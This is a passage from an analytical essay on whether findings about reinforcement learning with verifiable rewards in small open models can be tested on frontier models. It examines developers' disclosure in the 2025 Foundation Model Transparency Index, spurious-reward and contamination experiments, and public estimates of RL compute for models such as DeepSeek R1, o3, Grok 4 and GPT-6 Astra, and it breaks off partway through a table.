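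The same reviewer often couldn't tell what the evaluation scores in the safety report meant. He also found that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, in a way that always put Argon ahead. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after making Argon widely available. Outsiders therefore have little time to test a frontier model while it is still the latest one.

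### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of developers' disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into building a model, including data, compute and methods, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

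Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). This drop overstates how much individual companies cut back on disclosure, because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 derive from older ones, and 55 are new. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter. For example, any clear description of a model's capabilities earned a point in 2024, but in 2025 a company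 had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for during post-training, the stages after pretraining that include RL.

The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies, which had also taken part in 2024, averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so they may have lost points for information that was hard to find.

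Some of the decline is real, though. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, but the changed indicators make it hard to say how much of either drop reflects new secrecy.

There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results, with a warning that the criteria had changed.

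The scores for individual topics are more useful here than the trend. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for the five frontier developers into points.

| Company and model | Compute (of 9) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
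| xAI, Grok 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Even these low scores overstate how much the developers disclosed about compute. Nine companies scored at least one point for compute, and nine disclosed who provided their computers, so the single points for Google and xAI must be for naming the provider, which doesn't show how much computation they used. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run.

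The compute indicators cover the total for the final training run and the total including experiments, but don't separate RL from pretraining, so a developer could get a full score without revealing its RL compute. IBM went further than the Index required when it broke down the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model. Of about $10 million, it spent $2 million on the final pretraining run and another $2 million on post-training and its experiments. Developers can clearly publish such a breakdown, although IBM's model is small and its rivals would learn less from it than from the same figures for Astra.

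The indicator closest to RL tasks covers the capabilities a company optimised for in post-training. Seven companies earned that point, but Meta was the only one of the five frontier developers to do so. The other four scored only for publishing evaluation results. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

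Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily close these gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most of the notable models tracked in Stanford's annual AI Index came out without training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

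### The five developers compared

The next table shows what each developer has disclosed about each part of a recipe. The OpenAI entries come from Astra's training section, the EU summary and the evaluation notes in Astra's card. The Anthropic and Google entries come from their 2026 cards and the 2025 Index, and those from the Index have an older model's name in brackets. The xAI and Meta entries come only from the Index.

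| Developer and model | RL compute | Data and tasks | Base model | Algorithm | Evaluation settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Absent | Partly stated: broad data sources, no list of RL tasks | Partly stated: newly trained, no size or scores | Absent | Partly stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Absent (Claude 4) | Partly stated: broad data sources | Absent | Absent | Partly stated: results without code and prompts (Claude 4) |
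| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Absent (Gemini 2.5); type of chip named for Argon | Partly stated: broad data sources | Absent (Gemini 2.5) | Partly stated: general types of method | Partly stated: some scores hard to interpret |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Absent: no total for training either | Absent | Absent | Not scored | Partly stated: results without code and prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Absent: no total for training either | Partly stated: data size and target capabilities | Partly stated: architecture and open weights | Not scored | Partly stated: results without code and prompts |

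"Not scored" means the Index has no indicator for the RL algorithm. It does have indicators for the stages of training and the objective of each, but a company could satisfy both without naming its algorithm or settings.

The rows for xAI and Meta describe 2025 models that both companies have since replaced. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of published cards, includes Grok 4.6 from August 2026 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from September. Those cards may contain more or less than the table shows. Meta's row is especially likely to be out of date, because much of its credit comes from the open weights of Llama 4, and Muse Spark is from a different model family.

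The table also leaves out figures that developers have released piecemeal, such as a GPU count for Astra and compute multipliers for o3 and Grok 4. A compute multiplier is the ratio of one model's RL compute to another's, and doesn't show the absolute amount for either.

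## The view that the findings cannot be tested while recipes are hidden

So much of each recipe is undisclosed that one could conclude outsiders cannot test small-model findings against frontier models at all. Better access would only partly answer this worry. If OpenAI sold access to Astra's base version, outsiders could run the pass@256 comparison, but they would have to interpret the scores without knowing how OpenAI trained either version.

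### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the mistake

By itself, a finding about a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 450 steps implies nothing about Astra. A prediction about Astra also requires what philosophers call auxiliary assumptions: that the effect doesn't reverse with far more RL compute, that the frontier tasks resemble those in the study, and that the two base models are alike in the relevant ways. A failed prediction shows only that the finding or at least one of these assumptions is false.

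The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general, so it is known as the Duhem–Quine thesis. In a standard example from nineteenth-century astronomy, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, but none existed, and the error was in Newton's theory. Blaming the assumption was reasonable in both cases, and astronomers could check it separately by looking for the planet. The assumptions about frontier models concern private information, so outsiders cannot check them separately.

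Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a finding a 50% chance of being true of frontier models, and the prediction also needs three assumptions. If the finding and all three assumptions are true, the prediction is certain to succeed. Otherwise it fails half the time. Let a be the probability that all three assumptions are true, independently of the finding. A failed prediction then lowers the probability of the finding from 50% to

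(1 − a) / (2 − a)

With 97% confidence in each assumption, a is about 0.91 and the probability of the finding drops to 8%. With 60% confidence in each, a is about 0.22 and the probability drops only to 44%, so the test is weak evidence against the finding. The pessimistic view is that tests on frontier models are like the second case.

### Explaining away either result

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR does not extend the base model's reach in current open models. If the same is true of Astra, its base version would match or beat the finished model at pass@256. In a hypothetical test, a defender of the claim and a critic both see the scores.

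| Result | Who has to explain it | Available explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model well ahead | Defender | The finished model had learned from another model's solutions | Data sources for each stage |
| Finished model well ahead | Defender | The base version ran out of tokens or gave answers in the wrong format | Evaluation settings and the text of the attempts |
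| Base version catches up | Critic | The RL stage was short, or its tasks were too easy to teach anything new | RL compute and the task list |
| Base version catches up | Critic | The base version had seen the test problems | Pretraining and mid-training data |
| Base version catches up | Critic | The base version had learned from older models that went through RL | The same data, with its sources |

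If the base version caught up in mathematics but not in code, each side could use its own rows to explain away the half of the result it disliked. Because of the last two rows, a base version that catches up is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears.

These explanations are all plausible. Experiments on smaller models have shown that differences in the base model, the tasks and the evaluation can change what a study appears to find.

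### Training on coin flips

One of these experiments used deliberately bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. They kept the training problems and settings the same and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

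| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3), random and incorrect rewards usually did nothing or lowered the score. Many RLVR papers of the time had tested new methods only or mainly on Qwen models, where almost any reward could easily have produced the gains credited to the method.

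Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code, which appeared in 65% of its answers before training. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output instead. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Without any training, forcing each answer to open with a statement that it would use Python raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

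The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and nearly all of its gain from training came on problems where it stopped using code. RL moved the two models in opposite directions because of what each had learned earlier, even though they have the same developer and are similar in size.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of the cap on how far an update may change a token's probability. They push each token up as often as down, and without the cap these pushes should cancel out. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% and the cap is 20% of that in either direction. Downward pushes stop counting once the probability has fallen below 72%, but upward pushes always count, because the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. On balance, the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. When Shao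 and colleagues removed the cap, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they make this bias their main explanation.

### Memorised problems or familiar tasks

On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This suggests another explanation, that the model had memorised the older tests.

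Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised problems without access to Qwen's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model exactly completed any problem from a set released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

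They then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never beat the best of 16 attempts by its starting model, even with correct rewards. Sixteen attempts is a weak test of whether training took a model beyond what it could already do, but studying only Qwen would still have led to a different conclusion from studying only Llama.

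Mingqi Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from bad rewards. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways too. The answers are long decimals, the reward gives partial credit for close answers, and the longer expressions are hard for the model. Bad rewards may have failed on them because the task was unfamiliar.

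Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for that explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. They used a model's pass@k before training to measure how well it already suits a task, a property they call model–task alignment. In two categories of a logic test called KOR-Bench, they found no sign of contamination but strong pass@k for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If contamination were necessary, random rewards should have failed in both categories. Yet in one of them, Operation, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

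SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models nearly always failed at first, gave the opposite picture. With correct rewards, Qwen rose from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%. With random rewards, Llama fell to zero and Qwen reached only 10.2%. (Qwen's small gain doesn't fit the theory very well, since this was supposed to be a setting where random rewards fail.)

The effect of the amount of training data also varied by task. After RL on a single mathematics problem, Qwen scored between 58.7% and 65.2% on MATH-500, depending on the problem, not far below the 71.0% it reached with the full dataset. On SynLogic, it scored 2.4% or less after training on one or two examples, compared with 42.6% with the full dataset. A researcher who worked only on mathematics might conclude that RL needs almost no data because it only brings out existing ability, while one who worked only on these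 puzzles might conclude that RL teaches a great deal and needs plenty of data.

The dispute over bad rewards continues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that these rewards switch Qwen2.5 into retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on clipping and entropy (how varied the model's output is). It considers its training data uncontaminated because none of its datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. A review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

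The pessimistic view doesn't depend on who is right, because existing habits, memorised problems and familiarity with a task all come from pretraining and mid-training, and frontier developers publish very little about either. However, these experiments cast less doubt on ordinary RL than they might seem to. Frontier developers presumably try to reward correct answers, and Haoze Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards improved both models on all eleven tests, though by anything from 0.2 to 62.4 points. The results with bad rewards mainly show that a higher score after RL is poor evidence of what the model learned from the reward.

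Evaluation settings can mislead in a similar way. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on problems in the official chat format, which the models had not trained on. Much of the apparent gain from RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise several RL papers for using weak baselines, argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model gets a few worked examples in the prompt.

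### What happens when the earlier training is known

To show that earlier training causes the difference, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else fixed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) comes close. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Those tokens were the only initial difference between the checkpoints, and amounted to about 0.13% of the 3.9 trillion tokens that the model had already been trained on. Both checkpoints were then trained on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, but the results still differed. This shows that it can be risky to treat similar base models as equivalent, though ordinary RL may not be equally sensitive, because training on stored attempts with random rewards is far from a normal RL run.

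Mid-training may also explain some of the contrast between Qwen and Llama. The Carnegie Mellon study *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* cites experiments in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, responded to RL about as well as stronger Qwen models did. Its own experiments go further by controlling all the training data. They use models with only 100 million parameters and synthetic word problems whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. An answer counts as correct only if every step is right, which rules out lucky guesses.

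Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The experimenters then ran RL on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems of the kind covered in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever difficulty it trained on, which is the sharpening result. On harder problems, RL on tasks with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model could do reliably, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The same base model and algorithm can therefore produce results that support either side of the debate, depending on the tasks. The study suggests that this is why published results conflict: Yue and colleagues used mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while some studies that found new abilities used synthetic tasks that it hardly covers.

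Applying this explanation to Astra would require knowing which tasks were just beyond its base model's abilities and whether OpenAI trained on them. Another experiment in the study shows how detailed that knowledge might need to be. The experimenters varied how much of the pretraining data presented the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. When these examples made up 0.1% of the data or less, later RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

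In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens and 1% is 100 billion. OpenAI discloses only that Astra's text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a particular skill's share of the data is above or below such a threshold. The threshold for a large model could also be far from 1%, since the models studied were tiny and trained only on synthetic arithmetic.

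Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, offer a theoretical reason why the base model matters. For each step of a solution, they define a task-advantage ratio:

P(correct answer | the model takes the step) / P(correct answer | the model doesn't take it)

RL makes the step more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose a base model gets the right answer 30% of the time after taking a sound step and 10% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 3, so RL reinforces the step. Now suppose a weaker base model usually makes a mistake later on, so the sound step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, while a crude guess is still right 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.5, so RL trains the model not to take the sound step. These numbers are invented, but Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor base model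 can make RLVR settle on a worse method even when the problem is very simple.

But their proof can't settle whether RL creates new skills, because it assumes that the model already has a fixed set of skills and that training only changes when it uses them. They justify that assumption partly by citing Yue and colleagues.

### Base models that learn from RL-trained models

Astra's base version may be an exception to the assumption so far that base models are free of RL. OpenAI trained Astra partly on text from older models that had probably been through RL, and it may have used that text before Astra's own RL stage.

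This could mislead a careful test. Suppose an older base model can solve 600 of 1,000 problems within 256 attempts, and 700 after RL. The developer uses the RL-trained model's solutions in mid-training for a new model, whose base version can then solve the same 700. RL on the new model makes it more reliable but adds no further problems. An outsider who compares the new model before and after RL would find only sharpening, even though RL on the older model had made 100 of those problems solvable.

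The comparison would still correctly measure what the latest RL stage added to that model, but not what RL had contributed over several generations. That cumulative contribution is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether RL can teach a model something new. To measure it, they would need the older base model, the older finished model and a record of which outputs the developer reused.

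There is some indirect evidence that earlier RL hides the effect of later RL. Shao and colleagues also trained a few models that had already been through RL, and nearly every reward improved them very little. Learning from an RL-trained model's text isn't the same as going through RL, so a base model like Astra's might react differently.

OpenAI doesn't say in its public documents at which stage it used the older models' text. Even a developer that avoids synthetic data can't easily keep such text out of its training data. By the time OpenAI's web crawl for Astra ended, people had been posting reasoning models' output online for well over a year.

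### Limits of the argument

A claim can be falsifiable even if outsiders can't test it today. It is unfalsifiable only if no possible observation would count against it, and every explanation in the table of excuses depends on a fact that someone could check. OpenAI's own researchers could probably check most of these facts with records and checkpoints they already have.

The Qwen dispute also suggests that hidden data are less of a barrier than the pessimistic view implies. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5's training data private, but outsiders still found strong evidence of memorised tests, identified the models' tendency to write code, and showed that both affected published conclusions. They used incomplete problems, newly generated tasks and comparisons between model families. However, they could download the weights and train the models themselves, which they can't do with Astra, and researchers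 still haven't agreed on an explanation after more than a year of this work.

Many findings don't need frontier models. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used GRPO with some refinements from DAPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards from a short program's output to inputs that would produce it. They trained it on 18 functions and held out 6 others for testing. On new functions with outputs of the usual length, the model was right about 90% of the time and mostly reasoned backwards step by step. On the hardest variation, where the input and output had different lengths, its accuracy fell to 6%, and it often went back to trying digits by brute force.

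As a remedy, Pang and Wang mixed in problems with exactly one solution, which nearly doubled the use of step-by-step reasoning on the harder variations. Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the experiment, and whether the result is correct doesn't depend on what OpenAI keeps private about Astra. The private recipe is a problem only for the claim that Astra would fail in the same way.

Experiments on open models can also refute claims that are too sweeping. In controlled experiments, RLVR extended what 100-million-parameter models could solve. These results count against the claim that it can never do so, even if they reveal little about frontier training. How often the right conditions occur in a frontier run remains uncertain, and that depends on the recipe.

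On the pessimistic view, someone who cites hidden recipes to defend the sharpening claim against a contrary result at the frontier can't also assert that frontier RL only sharpens. Critics of the claim can't assume that a frontier developer's larger budget has produced new abilities.

If a developer offers access to a base version, the two sides could make the test much more useful by agreeing in advance on the token limit, the number of attempts and the problems, and by stating which unknown parts of the recipe would make them reject the result. A defender who had accepted the token limit could not then blame it for the base version's low score. The defender could still point to distillation or older models' outputs, because only the developer can rule them out.

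## The view that public fragments are enough to estimate RL compute

RL compute may be easier to estimate than the other hidden parts of a recipe, because it is a single quantity and companies sometimes publicize it. The pessimistic argument doesn't account for this possibility. Companies show bar charts on launch slides, compare one model's RL with another's, and tell journalists how many GPUs they used. Some researchers combine these fragments with published details of other models to estimate the size of a frontier RL run.

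Even a rough estimate of RL compute would help test the predictions about coverage. The longest run that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves included about 460,000 attempts. An outsider could tell whether a frontier run goes far beyond that by knowing its size to within roughly a factor of ten.

### Epoch AI's estimate for o1 and o3

In May 2025, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. The main piece was a chart from the livestream in which OpenAI announced o3. It plots AIME scores against training compute, and the final version of o3 sits at 10 times the compute of o1. (The philosopher Toby Ord has used such charts to judge how much the extra compute improved the scores, which is a separate question.)

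The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI thinks it was RL compute alone, because the first version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. If the axis measured total training compute, that version could hardly have done competition mathematics, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. The chart makes more sense if every point started from a fully pretrained model.

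To turn this multiplier into an absolute figure, Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1, since the two had similar test scores and DeepSeek had published much more about its training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated R1's RL compute at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of its pretraining compute. If o1 used the same amount, o3 used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI didn't commit to that figure for o3. It noted that o1 was probably a larger model than R1, judging by what it cost to run, so each attempt would have taken more computation. Outsiders also didn't know whether OpenAI or DeepSeek trained more efficiently.

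Two other models with published details show that a good score is a poor guide to RL compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used an estimated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of RL, under 1% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had only 90 RL steps, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems. Epoch AI guessed from a graph that attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens in total and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

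Nemotron's RL stage used nearly 4,000 times as much computation as Phi-4-reasoning's, yet both models had impressive scores. Both had first learned from solutions written by other reasoning models (R1 for Nemotron, OpenAI's o3-mini for Phi), so they benefited from RL that other companies had already done. This weakens the case for using R1 as a stand-in for o1, which rests largely on their similar scores.

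The last clue came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that they were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the small figures described any actual model, but took the remark as evidence of an upper limit. At the price DeepSeek paid for pretraining, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 10^26 FLOP.

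Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for RL than the largest training runs used in total, which was over 10^26 FLOP. It thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because R1 and Nemotron had both passed 10^23 FLOP.

### Checking the estimate for R1

The R1 figure is the one part of this chain that outsiders have since been able to check. Ege Erdil calculated it for Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, soon after the model's release in January 2025. Strictly, his calculation covers R1-Zero, the RL-only version, whose base model was DeepSeek-V3. He multiplied the number of attempts by their average length, and then by the FLOP per token:

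8,000 updates × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

2.1 × 10^12 tokens × 37 × 10^9 active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Erdil took the number of updates and the average length from DeepSeek's charts. DeepSeek hadn't stated how many problems it used per update or how many attempts it made at each, so he took both numbers from its earlier work. He called them the biggest source of uncertainty. For example, he thought it quite plausible that DeepSeek had used 512 problems per update instead of 1,024, which would halve the estimate.

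DeepSeek published the missing settings in *Nature* in September 2025 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The table compares these settings with Erdil's assumptions.

| | Erdil's assumption | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Problems per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts at each problem | 64 | 16 |
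| Attempts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per attempt | 4,000 on average | Limit of 32,768, then 65,536 after update 8,200 |

The real run made about 1% of the attempts Erdil had assumed. He had considered that his batch size might be off by a factor of two, but it was off by a factor of 128.

DeepSeek also disclosed the GPU time in the supplementary information to the *Nature* paper. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 started again from the base model, went through supervised fine-tuning and two RL stages, and took another 41,000 GPU-hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour.

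The two models are easy to mix up. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives R1's training time as 80 hours on the 512 chips. That omits R1-Zero's 198 hours, although the US$294,000 in the headline includes them. It also understates the RL behind R1, because DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's outputs, after cleaning them up, to prepare R1 for its own RL.

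Khatri and colleagues round R1-Zero's training time to 100,000 H800-hours and give it as 3.75% of pretraining compute. The percentage is a ratio of GPU-hours. Erdil had calculated from DeepSeek's figures that pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours, and 100,000 is 3.76% of that.

Using the chip speed and 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for Nemotron, R1-Zero's GPU hours come to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Erdil's estimate, but the published settings suggest it is still much too high.

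Putting the real number of attempts into Erdil's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. His average of 4,000 tokens per attempt is probably too low, because the published run went on for longer and its attempts became much longer after update 8,200. An average of 10,000 tokens would give 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or somewhat more, since each token takes more compute to process in a long text. The formula would give 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP only if attempts averaged about 69,000 tokens, which is more than DeepSeek allowed for any attempt.

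If R1-Zero took between 6 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, its utilisation was only about 2% to 4%. Erdil had considered a rate of around 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. DeepSeek's settings could explain such a low rate. DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192, or only 16 per GPU. The run had 650 rounds, so each took about 18 minutes on average, including the training. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Erdil assumed, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Many chips may have spent much of each round waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

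Erdil estimated that R1-Zero's RL took 20% of pretraining compute. The share was therefore nearly 4% in reported GPU-hours and perhaps 0.2% to 0.5% in FLOP. His cost estimate of about $1 million for turning V3 into R1 was much closer, at around three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported. He had assumed far too many attempts and far too high a utilisation, and these errors partly cancelled out when he converted FLOP into dollars.

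Of these errors, the one in the number of attempts matters most for the question of transfer. Erdil's figures imply that R1-Zero's run had over 1,000 times as many attempts as the longest run by Yue and colleagues. It actually had about 12 times as many, slightly fewer than the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. R1-Zero was a much larger model than any of theirs, but a well-funded open experiment could match its number of attempts.

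The error also affects the estimate for o3. If o1 resembled R1-Zero, multiplying by ten gives between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on which R1-Zero figure one uses. Nemotron's 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP relies on the same 30% utilisation, so it may also be too high. Both models that Epoch AI cited as passing 10^23 FLOP may have fallen short.

### The bars on xAI's Grok 4 slide

In July 2025, xAI said it had used 10 times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, The Information reported. A slide from the launch showed Grok 4's RL compute as about equal to its pretraining compute. The second comparison is more useful because outsiders can estimate pretraining compute in other ways. If the slide's bars were to scale and both models had the same pretraining, Grok 3's RL took about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

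It isn't clear how far to trust the bars. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, noted that the vertical axis had no labels and warned against treating the plot as precise. Without a unit, the bars could stand for GPU-hours or FLOP.

The estimate of RL compute relative to pretraining could change several-fold depending on whether the unit is GPU-time or FLOP. Suppose that pretraining and RL each used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million GPU-hours. At 35% utilisation, pretraining would amount to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If RL ran at a fifth of that efficiency, it would amount to about 5.4 × 10^25. The two bars would be the same height on a chart of GPU-time, but the pretraining bar would be five times as tall on a chart of FLOP.

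The figure of one-fifth is a guess based on prices. xAI charged five times as much for the tokens Grok 4 wrote as for those it read, which may reflect how much longer writing occupies the hardware. But prices also depend on what customers will pay. DeepSeek's run also suggests that the gap between pretraining and RL can be more than fivefold.

Khatri and colleagues cite both multipliers, from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4, as evidence that RL compute has grown quickly. They take these figures from the companies' announcements, so their paper doesn't independently confirm either one.

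Even an exact multiplier would not show how a developer used the extra compute, which matters for transfer. A developer can use 10 times the RL compute by making 10 times as many attempts, letting each attempt run 10 times as long, or training a larger model. The prediction that coverage shrinks as RL continues is mainly about the number of updates, which may have barely changed in the last two cases.

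### Cursor's comparison with pretraining

Cursor, a smaller company that makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding models, has been more explicit. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), it states that it built the model by scaling RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as the original Composer, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, and "20x further" means 20 times as much in total, RL for the original Composer used more than about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

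Post-training can include more than RL, however. For its next model, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), before RL began, Cursor continued next-token training on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, then extended the length of text the model could handle and did a little supervised fine-tuning. Cursor could count all of these stages as its own training on top of Moonshot's base model. If Composer 1.5 had a similar stage, its RL alone may not have used more compute than pretraining.

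The same ambiguity affects a figure for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that a launch graphic showed about 85% of the model's total compute going into Cursor's additional training and RL. This figure is second-hand, and it doesn't separate RL from the other training.

Cursor's ratio can't simply be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that builds on another's base model doesn't have to pretrain it, so it can put nearly all its compute into the later stages, while a frontier developer has to divide its compute between the two. The Beam model is a closer comparison, since Reflection did its own pretraining and may still have used more GPU-hours for RL than for pretraining.

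### What 100,000 GPUs leaves open

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a chip count instead of a multiplier. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman repeats the figure but declines to discuss the model's internal details.

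To estimate RL compute from this number, an outsider has to guess which chips were used, how efficiently they ran, how long the run lasted, and how much of that time went to RL. The table shows how some illustrative guesses change the estimate for exactly 100,000 GPUs.

| Unknown | Low guess | High guess | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 30 days | 120 days | 4 |
| Share of GPU-time spent on RL | 10% | 50% | 5 |
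| Utilisation during RL | 5% | 30% | 6 |
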